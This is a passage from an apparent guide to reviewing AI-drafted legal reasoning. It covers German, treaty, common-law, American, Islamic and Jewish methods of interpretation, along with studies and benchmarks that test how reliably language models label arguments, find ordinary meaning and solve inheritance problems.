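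The bicycle memorandum fails this check because it does not establish the intention to appropriate. The tool could easily fix this by adding that anyone who uses another person's bicycle for an hour intends to appropriate it. The conclusion would then follow, but only because of a new premise about what the law means, and that premise needs an external check.

The reviewer can now test the new definition against the canons of interpretation. It treats a short loan as appropriation, which stretches the word's meaning. The systematic objection is that section 248b would add very little if every unauthorised ride were theft. The section could still apply to someone who misuses a bicycle already in their possession, but the existence of a separate offence makes the broad definition hard to defend. Because the premise fails, so does the conclusion. The external check also covers facts, so the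 reviewer would want to know what evidence there is that the man planned to return the bicycle.

It makes sense to do the internal check first because it is quicker and exposes unstated premises. Almost any argument can pass if enough premises are added, so when one passes, the reviewer has learned only what it depends on.

### Can language models recognise the canons?

A program that could label each interpretive argument in a draft would save the reviewer time. Ringe, a researcher at the Freie Universität Berlin, built a benchmark from 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court to test whether models can do this. A doctoral student in law labelled every sentence of the court's reasons in 15 decisions. In the other 13, the student recorded only selected passages in which the court used the canons of interpretation.

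People need to know what an argument supports before they can label it. Ringe calls this the "reading" and defines it as the court's own claim that a specific provision has a particular content in the abstract. This definition excludes statements about one party's case alone (subsumption), bare repetitions of the statute, and claims that rest only on precedent. Ringe also excludes statements that a provision is void or inapplicable, and the steps of a proportionality test (which courts use, for example under the European Convention on Human Rights, to decide whether a measure goes too far for its aim), because they do not settle which cases the provision covers.

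Whether a sentence makes a grammatical or a systematic argument depends on which provision the court is interpreting. For example, section 46 of the Federal Electoral Act provides that a member of parliament loses the seat if there is a "redetermination" of the election result. The court quoted this word while discussing section 37 and whether the "electoral act" ends on the evening of the main election, so that a supplementary election begins a new one. The sentence about section 46 supports that reading of section 37, which makes it a systematic argument, even though it looks like a grammatical argument about section 46.

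Ringe tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and MiniMax M3, giving each model prompts written by an expert and versions of those prompts revised by an automatic optimiser. The optimised prompts did not consistently help.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For the systematic canon, precision $P$ is the share of sentences labelled systematic that really were, and recall $R$ is the share of the systematic sentences that the model found. The score is

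$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The test set for each canon had 120 examples, 30 of them positive. With the expert prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 20 of the 30 systematic arguments and wrongly labelled seven other examples as systematic. Its precision was 20/27, or 74.1%, and its recall was 20/30, or 66.7%. Its F1 score was 70.2 out of 100, compared with 40 for a program that labelled every example as systematic.

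Mean F1 scores across seven yes-or-no tasks ranged from 70.4 to 79.2, depending on the model and prompt. Only four of these tasks concern the canons. Another task, spotting claims that rest on precedent alone, raises the means because every model scored above 93 on it. Among the canons, grammatical arguments were the easiest to identify, with a mean of 82.9, followed by teleological (70.9), historical (70.2) and systematic arguments (58.4). Three of the eight results for the systematic canon were below 48, not far above the score for always answering yes.

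The models often relied on superficial cues, treating the German word for "wording" as a sign of a grammatical argument and a citation of any second provision as a sign of a systematic one. They also missed systematic arguments that named no second provision, perhaps partly because Ringe's prompt included an instruction to look for one. When an argument ran over several sentences, the models often overlooked the later ones. A reviewer using such a tool can therefore expect it to miss parts of long arguments and to find systematic reasoning where a draft merely cites a neighbouring section.

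In practice the task would be harder than these scores suggest. Ringe gave the models the reading and the provision it concerned before asking about the canon, which removes much of the difficulty in the electoral-law example. In a separate task, the models had to name the provision whose content a sentence determined, and their F1 scores for individual citations were between 28.4 and 42.4. The benchmark did not test how well a model classifies an argument after naming the wrong provision. The test sets are also small, one person supplied all the labels, and the four models do not include the most capable closed ones.

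The benchmark does not test whether the arguments are good. A model gets full credit for recognising a historical argument even if the court misread the parliamentary debate. Ringe made this choice deliberately and left Larenz's point about the views of individual politicians out of the definition of historical interpretation, partly because including it would have required judging whether the court had interpreted soundly. The texts were written by judges, so the results also don't show how well the models would label AI drafts. At best, a reviewer could use a high-scoring tool to identify the arguments in a draft, but would still have to do the external check.

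### Treaties and the Vienna Convention

Treaties have their own written rules of interpretation, set out in Articles 31 to 33 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 31, an interpreter must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble and annexes. Interpreters must also take account of later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning, later practice that establishes such an agreement, and relevant rules of international law. If the parties intended a special meaning for a term, that meaning applies.

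The canons look familiar, but the Convention arranges them differently. The International Law Commission (2018), a United Nations body of legal experts, describes treaty interpretation as "a single combined operation". A lawyer therefore can't rely on the dictionary alone when a word seems clear, or treat purpose as a separate consideration that overrides the text. If a draft discusses the ordinary meaning of a treaty term but never mentions the treaty's object and purpose, the reviewer should send it back even if the dictionary definition is correct.

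Under Article 32, drafting history is a supplementary means of interpretation. A lawyer may use it to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31. It can determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If an AI memorandum quotes a delegate's speech to overturn the ordinary meaning of a term, it must first explain why Article 31 did not settle the matter, even if the quotation is accurate and shows what the delegates wanted.

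Article 33 deals with treaties in several languages, a problem that a model working from an English translation may never detect. Each authentic version is equally authoritative unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. The terms are presumed to have the same meaning in every version. If applying Articles 31 and 32 does not remove a difference, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles the texts in view of the treaty's object and purpose. The reviewer should find out which versions are authentic and, if the argument depends on one word, check it in each.

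The same statement from the drafting debates can therefore carry very different weight. A German lawyer who follows the subjective theory would naturally start with it, while one who follows the objective theory would treat it as useful background. In a treaty case it is supplementary, and in a German criminal case it can't justify a conviction that the words of the offence do not allow. A reviewer has to know which method governs to judge whether an argument from the statement is strong, weak or out of place.

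The name of a statute does not always show which method of interpretation governs it. Many provisions of German private law implement European Union directives, and courts must interpret them in conformity with the directive, so a memorandum that relies only on debates in the German parliament may have used the wrong materials. For a tax treaty, an explanation that the German government gave to its own parliament shows at most how one party understood the treaty. Whoever decides which sources an AI draft should use should also name the governing method, because it determines what those sources can prove.

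## Precedent and statutory meaning in the common-law tradition

In common-law countries, many of the rules a reviewer has to check come from earlier judgments and have no official wording. A judgment explains how a court decided one dispute, and lawyers have to identify its ratio decidendi, the reasoning that was necessary to the result and therefore binds later courts. Anything else the judge says about the law is an obiter dictum, which may persuade a later court but does not bind it.

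To check an argument from precedent, the reviewer writes the ratio in one sentence, lists the material facts (those the ratio depended on), and compares them with the facts of the new case. A court can distinguish (decline to apply) a precedent if the two cases differ in a way that matters to the rule.

### A snail, some underwear and a windscreen

In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer at a café in Paisley, Scotland. She said that a decomposed snail had come out of the opaque bottle and that she had fallen ill. A friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract to rely on, and she sued the manufacturer for negligence. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided by three to two that she had a good claim if she could prove her facts. Lord Atkin, in the majority, wrote that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours",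 by which he meant anyone their acts would closely and directly affect.

Suppose an AI tool drafts a memorandum for a driver who was cut when her windscreen shattered a year after she bought the car. According to the draft, the House of Lords held in *Donoghue* that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure their neighbours, so the glass maker is liable because it could foresee that a faulty windscreen would injure a driver. The case is real and Lord Atkin did write about neighbours, so someone who quickly checks whether the case supports the claim might not notice that the draft misstates the holding.

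Eugene Wambaugh, an American law professor, proposed a test in the 1890s that catches this error. The reviewer reverses the proposition and asks whether the court could still have reached the same result. Even if people owed no general duty to their neighbours, the House of Lords could have ruled for Donoghue on a narrower rule about manufacturers, so the draft has cited a remark as a holding. The test is known to fail when a court gives two independent grounds for its decision. Reversing either ground leaves the result unchanged, so neither passes the test, yet English courts treat both as binding.

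The narrower rule is that a manufacturer owes consumers a duty of care if it sells a product meant to reach them as it left the factory, with no reasonable possibility of inspection on the way. The draft also equates duty with liability. The House of Lords decided the case on assumed facts, and no court ever found that there was a snail in the bottle or that the manufacturer had been careless.

*Grant v Australian Knitting Mills* (1936) helped show which facts in *Donoghue* were material. A man developed severe dermatitis from woollen underwear that contained leftover chemicals. The manufacturer argued that the ginger beer in *Donoghue* had been in a sealed bottle, whereas a shop could have handled the underwear. The Privy Council, which heard appeals from Australia, refused to distinguish *Donoghue* on this ground because the essential point was that the product reached the user with the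 same defect it had when it left the factory.

In *Evans v Triplex Safety Glass* (1936), a windscreen shattered about a year after the car was bought, and the claim against the glass maker failed. The judge pointed to the time that had passed, the car maker's chance to examine the glass, and the possibility that someone had strained it while fitting it. These facts make it less certain that the injury came from a defect already present, but unnoticed, when the glass left the factory. The driver's case looks much more like *Evans*, which the draft never mentions.

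A language model can quickly list many differences between two cases, so the reviewer should check whether each one affects the reason for the rule. Competent lawyers may still disagree about how broadly to state a case's ratio, the reasoning that binds later courts. A remark outside the ratio can also gain authority if later courts adopt it, as they did when they applied Lord Atkin's neighbour principle from Donoghue v Stevenson well beyond product cases. A draft that relies on the broad version of that principle should cite those later decisions.

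Sometimes a distinction depends on a disputed fact. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) describes *Ross v. United States*, in which a Washington, D.C. court overturned the conviction of a woman who had left her dog in a car on a hot day. The majority relied on *Jordan*, a 1970 case that reversed a conviction for leaving a dog outside in the cold because nobody had proved that the dog would suffer. Judge Joshua Deahl dissented and distinguished *Jordan*, reasoning that everyone knows a hot car is dangerous, while the danger of a cold day is less clear. He cited ChatGPT, which gave a firm yes about the car and roughly "it depends" about the cold, but he warned that it is not a good proxy for common knowledge. A reviewer of such an argument would have to check whether common knowledge can fill the gap in the evidence and whether the danger really is common knowledge.

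### Textualism and purposivism

American lawyers disagree about what a judge should look for in a statute. Textualists look for the meaning the words had for an ordinary reader when the legislature enacted them. They accept dictionaries from the period, grammar, examples of usage and the rest of the statute as evidence. Most reject committee reports and speeches, because the legislature voted only on the text. Purposivists read the words in light of the problem the legislature was trying to solve, and they think reports and debates can be good evidence of that problem. These materials overlap with those of the civil-law canons, but many American judges treat textualism and purposivism as rivals.

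The 1892 Supreme Court case *Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* illustrates the difference. A federal act prohibited paying a foreigner's passage to the United States under a contract to perform "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired a pastor from England. The court ruled for the church because Congress had been worried about cheap manual labour, and it cited a committee report as evidence. A textualist would answer that a pastor performs a service. The act also exempted actors, artists, lecturers and singers but not pastors, which suggests that it covered pastors.

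The reviewer should identify the draft's stated standard of interpretation and disregard any evidence that standard excludes. If the stated standard is ordinary meaning, a draft that relies on a committee report has changed standards partway through. A dictionary from 2020 is weak textualist evidence of what a statute from 1885 means. A purposivist draft needs evidence of the purpose it attributes to the statute, as a teleological argument does in Germany. Some judges combine the approaches, and a draft can too if it explains why.

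The court hearing the case may also have its own rules for interpreting statutes. Since *Pepper v Hart* (1993), English courts have accepted clear statements to Parliament by a bill's promoter as evidence of a statute's meaning if the statute is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to absurdity. Grimmelmann and colleagues imagine an AI judge that is a textualist in insurance cases but consults legislative history in shipping cases. Each opinion might look sound by itself, so a reviewer would have to compare several to notice the inconsistency.

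### Language models as evidence of ordinary meaning

Textualists need evidence of how people use words. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that language models could supply some of it and help courts find the ordinary meaning of contract terms, measure ambiguity and fill gaps. They presented models as cheap tools to supplement a judge's judgment and rejected replacing judges with robots.

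Arbel and Hoffman used *Famiglio*, a dispute over a prenuptial agreement, as one of their examples. The wife had filed for divorce, withdrawn the petition and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on whether the first or the second filing determined the length of the marriage. Arbel and Hoffman gave the clause to an OpenAI model, asked which filing counted and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next word of its answer. It assigned 94.72% to "second" and 0.68% to "first".

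Kevin Newsom, a textualist judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, took up the idea that year in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. The question was whether an insurance policy for landscaping covered a man who had installed an in-ground trampoline. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether the installation counted. ChatGPT and Google's Bard both answered yes. He argued that models learn from an enormous amount of real usage, and that judges can publish their full queries but rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

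Readers could mistake Newsom's discussion of "landscaping" in *Snell* for a holding on the word's meaning. The majority decided the case without ruling on the word, and Newsom discussed it in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result.

Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The answers varied in wording but agreed that it requires tangible force. The robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the court still held that the longer sentence for physical restraint applied. The answers therefore did not simply repeat the court's view, though this does not show that they were right about ordinary English.

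### How stable the answers are

Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated several of these experiments. The model from the *Famiglio* example was no longer available, so they gave the same question to its successor, which was more than twice as likely to write "first" as "second". The result also depended on how the sentence began. In "the ___ filing", the model was twice as likely to write "first", but in "the date of the ___ filing" it was five times as likely to write "second".

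A little probability explains the problem. To find out how likely a model is to conclude that the second filing counts, one would have to add up the probabilities of all the answers that reach this conclusion:

$$P(\text{second filing counts})=\sum_{s\in S}\ \prod_{i}P(w_i\mid \text{question},\,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

Here $S$ is the set of those answers, and $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the words of one answer $s$. The 94.72% figure is one factor in this calculation. Arbel and Hoffman had themselves warned against taking that figure literally, because an answer could also begin "The first filing would not control".

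Turning the question into multiple choice did not solve the problem. Most versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 tended to choose option A, whichever filing it named, so two models can agree for a reason unrelated to the contract.

The trampoline result was unstable too. When the critics put Newsom's questions to GPT-3.5, it answered that the installation was not landscaping. They found that small differences in the model's first answer affected its second. If its definition of landscaping ended with "other features", for example, the model was three times as likely to include the trampoline as to exclude it. Across 1,000 repetitions, Newsom's wording produced yes about twice as often as no, while asking "whats landscaping mean?" produced no six times as often as yes.

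Another experiment concerned the word "flood" in an insurance policy after Hurricane Katrina. Arbel and Hoffman had used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text as a point in space, to measure how close the policy's clause was to various causes of flooding. If $u$ and $v$ are two such points and $r$ is the point from which one views them, the cosine distance between them is

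$$d_r(u,v)=1-\frac{(u-r)\cdot(v-r)}{\lVert u-r\rVert\,\lVert v-r\rVert}$$

Natural and man-made causes were mixed together in the results, which Arbel and Hoffman took as support for the view that a flood can be man-made. Grimmelman and colleagues tried another reasonable viewpoint $r$ and another way to put the models' scores on a common scale. Changing only the scale made the result inconclusive, and changing only the viewpoint made the test fail its own check with unrelated words. Changing both largely separated natural from man-made causes, which reversed the conclusion.

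These tests are strong evidence against relying on one query or one unexplained chart. They are weaker evidence of how often current models change their answers, because the critics mostly used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that generation, and much more capable models have since replaced them.

### Whether the answers measure ordinary meaning

A stable model could still measure the wrong thing. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that a rule favouring the party with the longer name would be entirely predictable. Exposure to a lot of text isn't enough either, since Google's scanners have processed millions of books and aren't authorities on English. A model's answer may reflect how people use a word, but it may also reflect the style of the question or what users liked during training, so someone has to show that word usage is the main influence.

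One check is to compare the model's answers with people's. The critics cite a study by Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams that compared GPT-3.5's answers about statutory terms with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Three of the four ways of asking the model produced results that differed significantly from the survey. Newsom's check was more informal. He noted that the answers matched his own impression, and was reassured when repeated queries produced similar ones. But asking one model thirty times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than surveying thirty people, and it does not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

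The critics also argue that no experiment can establish whether a model's interpretation is correct, because legal meaning has no accessible ground truth. Researchers can at most measure how closely a model's answers match surveys, dictionaries or judges' opinions.

### Recovering a hidden contract term

*Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) responds to this objection by creating a ground truth. Arbel and Hoffman took three real contracts, hid a clause in each and wrote a dispute that the clause would settle. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The 465 lay readers chose correctly 55% of the time, and the 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Six language models, each run twenty times, averaged 88%. The models scored 87% on a set of 119 recent contracts, most of them too new to have been in the training data of at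 least two of the models.

Given only the title and the question, the models still chose correctly 68% of the time, more often than the lawyers did with the contract in front of them. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and a third from the specific text. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. In the larger set, accuracy was about 94% for clauses that followed the usual market or legal rule and 60% for clauses that departed from it, though a model classified the clauses. This kind of evidence would therefore pose the greatest risk to a party that negotiated an unusual term.

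Agreement between models did not reliably show that an answer was right either. All six models got the same five contracts wrong in the larger set, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. In one of the original disputes, a drinks company had forecast that it would need extra bottles and then refused to take them. Of the 84 model runs that correctly found the company liable, none chose the right price.

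Arbel and Hoffman propose that litigants offer model outputs as evidence. A party would disclose the model, its version, the prompt and the system instructions, and its opponent could run a different query. The judge would weigh both and give reasons, and the ruling could be appealed. In their example, a model assigns 87% to one reading of a contract. A court would still have to ask how the party obtained that number. The critics examined an earlier example in which GPT-4 wrote "90%" and found that the model had given only about a 54% probability to producing that text.

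### What each side has answered

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Grimmelman and colleagues object to a judge querying a model in private, because the parties cannot challenge the result, but they accept outputs that a litigant offers and defends against an opponent. They compare this with trademark cases, where experts survey consumers and the other side disputes the wording of the questions. The wider debate continues, and in September Shniger (2026) still called it a controversy in *Clashing swords over the black box of AI legal interpretation*.

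Arbel and Hoffman show that a model's interpretations can be tested against a known answer, at least for contract terms that the parties agreed and wrote down. They concede that the experiment provides little evidence about points on which the parties disagreed or deliberately left a gap. It also provides little evidence about statutes. The question in *Snell* was whether "landscaping", a word already in the text, covered a trampoline, which is a different task from guessing a missing clause. Arbel and Hoffman suggest only that the method could "maybe" extend to statutory interpretation.

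Researchers have partly answered the complaint about instability. The newer models they tested usually agreed with one another, and the researchers shuffled the answer options so that a preference for option A could not produce the result. But individual models' results ranged from 70% to 100% on the original contracts. In a further test, models answered yes or no to whether one party should win and then to whether the other should, and their answers were inconsistent about 15% of the time.

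They also suggest that parties name a model in the contract, so that nobody can pick a favourable one after a dispute begins. That still leaves open the wording of the question, which the critics found could change the answer. The critics had already argued that parties who can foresee a dispute in enough detail to agree on the prompt might as well settle the point itself.

The critics have not shown that models do worse than the alternatives. They acknowledge research by Kevin Tobia in which judges who used dictionaries or searched large collections of text ended up further from ordinary people's understanding than judges who used neither, and they accept that models might outperform both tools. Their article appeared before *Generative Gap Filling* and does not address the masking experiment.

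Janeček proposes that models score only readings that people have written. For the park rule, these readings might be that it bans motor transport, everything on wheels except wheelchairs, or anything that can carry people or goods. He stresses that such a score is always relative to a particular model, and suggests building models of the language of one period, one legal system or even one judge. A model of how people used words in the year a statute was enacted would suit a textualist.

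This approach addresses the worry about who does the interpreting, and the lawyer's list makes the choice between readings visible, but reliability remains a concern. Janeček reports no tests, and comparing embedded texts gave unreliable results in the flood experiment, where the result depended on the viewpoint and the scale. The model also cannot choose a reading that the lawyer left off the list.

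A reviewer who finds model output cited as evidence of meaning can ask for the exact prompt, the model's version and every answer it gave. The reviewer can then reword the question and see whether the answer changes. Many AI drafts will rely on model output as evidence of meaning without citing it. If a tool writes that the "ordinary meaning" of a word includes trampolines and cites no dictionary, usage or precedent, the only support is the tool's own prediction. The reviewer should treat that sentence as an unproved premise and look for evidence that is acceptable under the governing method of interpretation.

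## Analogy and the authority to interpret in Islamic and Jewish law

A common-law judge who extends or distinguishes a precedent has to decide which similarities between two cases matter. Muslim and Jewish jurists have argued about the same problem for over a thousand years, and both traditions have names for the steps of an analogy and the ways it can fail. They developed these terms for religious purposes. Islamic jurisprudence (fiqh) is the human effort to understand what God requires, and Jewish law (halakha) governs life under the commandments of the Torah. Many millions of people follow Islamic or Jewish law in prayer, diet, marriage and trade, and some now ask chatbots their questions about it.

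### Wine and its effective cause

Sunni jurists usually name four sources of law: the Qur'an, the practice of the Prophet Muhammad (the Sunna), the consensus of scholars, and analogy (*qiyas*). To draw an analogy, a jurist starts from a case with a known ruling, identifies the effective cause (*'illa*) of that ruling, finds the same cause in a new case, and applies the ruling there.

In the standard teaching example, the original case is grape wine, which the Qur'an forbids, and the new case is a drink fermented from dates. The effective cause is that wine intoxicates. Date wine intoxicates too, so the prohibition covers it.

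Jurists disagreed even about this example. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet, every intoxicant is wine. A jurist who relies on this saying needs no analogy, because the text already covers date wine. Abu Hanifa, the eighth-century founder of the Hanafi school, took "wine" to mean fermented raw grape juice. He forbade grape wine of this kind in any quantity, but forbade some other drinks only in the amount that makes a person drunk. Later Hanafis mostly adopted the stricter view.

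Some jurists reject qiyas (analogy) altogether, among them Ibn Hazm, an eleventh-century scholar of the literalist Zahiri school. Twelver Shi'i jurists generally reject it too, unless a text states the cause of the ruling. *Artificial Reasoning and Islamic Law* (Omran, Hassan and Hassan, 2026) explains that the four main Sunni schools accept it to different degrees. Hanafis sometimes prefer an analogy to an uncorroborated report about the Prophet, while Hanbalis use analogy only when the texts give no guidance. A reviewer therefore has to know which school a draft follows before judging its analogies.

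Most jurists also distinguish the cause of a ruling from its purpose. A traveller may shorten certain prayers. The cause of this ruling is the journey, and its purpose is to relieve hardship. A builder who works all day in the heat near home may suffer more than a passenger in a comfortable carriage, but only the passenger may shorten the prayers. If a language model extends the rule to the builder because of his hardship, its reasoning wrongly treats the purpose as the cause.

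### Extracting, refining and verifying the cause

When no text states the cause, the jurist has to extract it. One method is to list the features of the original case and eliminate those that cannot explain the ruling. If $F(x)$ is the set of features of a drink $x$, and grape juice and vinegar are both permitted, the remaining candidates are

$$F(\text{wine})\setminus\big(F(\text{grape juice})\cup F(\text{vinegar})\big)$$

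Wine is a liquid, comes from grapes and intoxicates. Juice and vinegar share the first two features but are permitted, which leaves intoxication as the reason for the ban. But the combination "comes from grapes and intoxicates" also survives, since neither juice nor vinegar has both features, and that is close to Abu Hanifa's position. Elimination can't settle the dispute, so a jurist needs other evidence, such as the Prophet's saying. *Computational Extraction of Legal Causes via al-Sabr wa al-Taqsim* (2026) proposes a formal version of this process of elimination for closed chapters of Islamic law, and claims only to model the internal logic of a school as it stands.

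The jurist refines the cause of a ruling by removing irrelevant features of the case. In one report, a man told the Prophet that he had slept with his wife while fasting in Ramadan, and the Prophet told him how to atone. Nobody thought that the man's tribe or the year mattered. Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists concluded that the cause was intercourse during the fast. Hanafis and Malikis considered the intercourse irrelevant too and took the cause to be deliberately breaking the fast, so they hold that someone who deliberately eats owes the same atonement.

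Finally, the jurist checks that the cause is present in the new case. Ibn Taymiyya, a Hanbali jurist who died in 1328, held that hashish intoxicates and that its users deserve the fixed penalty for drinking wine. The Maliki jurist al-Qarafi had argued a few decades earlier that hashish corrupts the mind without intoxicating it, so that penalty did not apply. They disagreed about how the drug affects people, and texts about wine could not answer that question.

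Suppose an AI tool answers that kombucha, a fermented tea, is forbidden because wine contains alcohol and so does kombucha. The reviewer can put a question to each step:

- Where did the tool find the cause, and which rival causes did it rule out? It chose alcohol rather than intoxication and gave no source. Ripe fruit and bread can contain traces of alcohol too.
- Which features did it ignore, and why? It ignored the strength of the drink, which may matter a great deal.
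- What evidence shows that the cause is present in the new case? Many jurists forbid even a small amount of anything that intoxicates in large amounts, so the tool would need evidence of what a large amount of this kombucha does.

The answer may still turn out to be right for a strong kombucha, but the tool has not shown it.

### Who may give a ruling

The standing of an analogy depends on who makes it, even when it is well constructed. A mujtahid is a jurist qualified to derive rulings from the sources. A mufti gives legal opinions (fatwas) to people who ask for them, and a muqallid follows the rulings of others. Scholars have drawn up more detailed lists, and Omran and colleagues cite one with six levels. The requirements for a mujtahid include mastery of Arabic, knowledge of the Qur'an and of reports about the Prophet, skill in analogy, and moral integrity.

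According to another saying of the Prophet, a judge who reasons carefully earns two rewards for a right answer and one for a wrong answer. Jurists have long disagreed about whether each question has a single right answer or every qualified jurist who reasons properly is right. On either view, a qualified jurist's honest mistake has a standing that a layman's lucky guess lacks. In the 1980s, Wael Hallaq, a historian of Islamic law, challenged earlier historians' claim that the "gate" of independent reasoning closed around the tenth century.

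Giving fatwas requires more than learning. According to Omran and colleagues, the thirteenth-century Shafi'i scholar al-Nawawi held that even an expert in legal theory needs practical experience, or he may misunderstand the incident he is asked about. Al-Qarafi told muftis to ask a visitor from another region about the customs there and base the ruling on those customs.

Omran and colleagues compared language models with four of these ranks. They concluded that models can partly imitate a theorist who classifies and summarises the law, and that models recall far more than a muqallid does. But they judged models inadequate as muftis, because a model lacks information about the questioner's intentions, local customs and the likely consequences of a ruling. They also judged models unsatisfactory at the work of jurists who weigh conflicting opinions within a school, because they thought models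 present several positions without assessing the evidence for each.

The comparison reviews other people's research and includes no new tests, so it is more useful for showing how the ranks might apply to models than for measuring what models can do. The argument about context is also weaker for a system that asks follow-up questions, as al-Qarafi wanted muftis to do. Someone would still have to decide which questions matter and take responsibility for the answer, and religious authorities have been cautious about this. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the council of Nahdlatul Ulama, an Indonesian Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas. A Saudi "Fatwa Robot" uses only fatwas that scholars have already checked and connects the user to a scholar when those fatwas don't cover a question.

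### What the tests found

Elmahjub and colleagues built a test of 718 items from 38 legal works, covering seven schools and about 1,200 years. The best of nine models, GPT-5, answered 67.65% correctly when the prompt included examples, and the researchers classed 21.25% of its answers as hallucinations. That category included every wrong answer, along with partly correct answers that contained invented material. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

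The models did worse on exact details than on explanations. No model scored above 56% at listing the conditions for a legal act, such as a valid contract, but GPT-5 correctly explained the cause or rationale of a ruling in 52 of 63 items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied analogies to new facts correctly in ten of twelve items, but in only seven when the prompt included examples. Omran and colleagues cite this benchmark for "weak performances" on causes and analogies, but that description does not fit the best models' results.

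Those results are still limited evidence of skill at analogy, because the test had only twelve items and the researchers scored only final answers. In one sample question, the model must name the cause that invalidates a sale of "one of two garments" and connect it to the Arabic term for dispute. Mentioning that term reveals much of the answer, because the concern is that the parties will quarrel over which garment was sold.

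The benchmark also included 51 questions with false premises. One asked for the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa required for a *salam* contract, in which the buyer pays now for later delivery. He required six, but Llama 4 Maverick listed eight. When the prompt contained no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted three of the 51 false premises and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 41. A reviewer should therefore check the question as well as the answer, since an error in the answer may have started in the question.

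Inheritance is easier to test because the rules assign fractions of the estate. Suppose a woman leaves a husband, a mother and one full sister. Under the majority Sunni rules their shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 4/3. Jurists reduce the shares proportionally (*'awl*), so the husband and sister get 3/8 each and the mother gets 1/4. In Twelver Shi'i law the mother excludes the sister, and the mother and husband each get half, so a reviewer has to know which school applies to mark the answer.

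Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026), in *MAWARITH*, assembled 12,500 such problems in Arabic, following the majority Sunni view, and used 500 for testing. They scored each answer as

$$0.3\,S_h+0.3\,S_s+0.1\,S_a+0.3\,S_f$$

where $S_h$ scores the list of heirs, $S_s$ the initial shares, $S_a$ the choice of adjustment and $S_f$ the final shares. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.901, and five open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, all scored below 0.45.

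Gemini's average of 0.901 overstates how well it did, because it identified the heirs without any error in only 390 of the 500 cases. The score also counts a share as correct if it is within 0.1 of the right fraction. If a model forgot the proportional reduction in the example above, its final share for the mother would be 1/3 instead of 1/4, which would count as correct. The whole answer would score 0.7, even though its shares would add up to a third more than the estate.

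Some models cited a real source but applied only part of it. In one case, a man was survived by his parents and four maternal half-sisters, and the half-sisters inherited nothing because his father was alive. A model gave the mother 1/3, citing verse 4:11 of the Qur'an. But the same verse reduces her share to 1/6 if the deceased has siblings, and on the majority view this applies even when the siblings inherit nothing.

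Multiple-choice tests would not reveal where such an answer went wrong. In *Benchmarking the Legal Reasoning of LLMs in Arabic Islamic Inheritance Cases*, AlDahoul (2025) scored up to 92.7% on inheritance questions by having three models vote, but Bouchekif and colleagues point out that a correct choice can still rest on invalid reasoning. They took their reference answers from an ordinary inheritance calculator, which a reviewer can also use. The reviewer would check the list of relatives against the documents, enter it into the calculator, and compare the resulting fractions with those in the answer.

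### From the lesser case to the greater

Jurists sometimes argue that a rule applies even more strongly to a new case than to the original. *The Algorithm of Islamic Jurisprudence (Fiqh) with Validation of an Entscheidungsproblem* (2016) gives a common Islamic example. The Qur'an forbids saying "ugh" to one's parents because it hurts them, so it must also forbid beating them, which hurts more. Many Muslim jurists treat this as part of the verse's meaning and don't call it an analogy.

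Jewish law calls this inference *kal va-chomer*, "light and heavy". The Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law compiled around the year 200, applies it to damage by animals, distinguishing "tooth and foot" (ordinary eating and trampling) from "horn" (goring by an ox that has not made a habit of it).

| Type of damage | In a public place | On the victim's property |
|---|---|---|
| Tooth and foot | Owner pays nothing | Owner pays in full |
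| Horn | Owner pays half | ? |

Rabbi Tarfon argued that the law treats horn more strictly than tooth and foot in a public place. Since the owner pays in full for tooth and foot on the victim's property, he must surely pay in full for horn there. The other sages answered that the conclusion need only match the case it came from, so the owner pays half for horn on the victim's property, as he does in public.

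Another way to refute a *kal va-chomer* is to find a relevant difference that makes the supposedly lighter case stricter. An objector could reply to Rabbi Tarfon that animals eat and trample every day, so an owner should expect such damage, while goring is unusual. That may be why the owner pays in full for tooth and foot, a reason that doesn't apply to horn.

The Talmud, the later record of rabbinic debate on the Mishnah, includes a deliberately bad argument. According to one saying, nobody should sit on the high court unless he can prove from the Torah that a dead creeping animal is pure, although the Torah declares it impure. The sage Rav argued that a snake's carcass is pure even though snakes kill and so add to the impurity in the world, so a creeping animal that doesn't kill should surely be pure too. The reply in the Talmud is that a thorn can also kill and is still pure, so the power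 to kill has nothing to do with purity.

Scholars disagree about what kind of argument *kal va-chomer* is. In 1901 Adolf Schwarz identified it with Aristotle's syllogism, a deduction from general premises. Louis Jacobs later disagreed, arguing that it compares two cases. The rabbis generally did not allow a court to impose a punishment based on a *kal va-chomer* alone, much as a German court may not extend a criminal offence by analogy.

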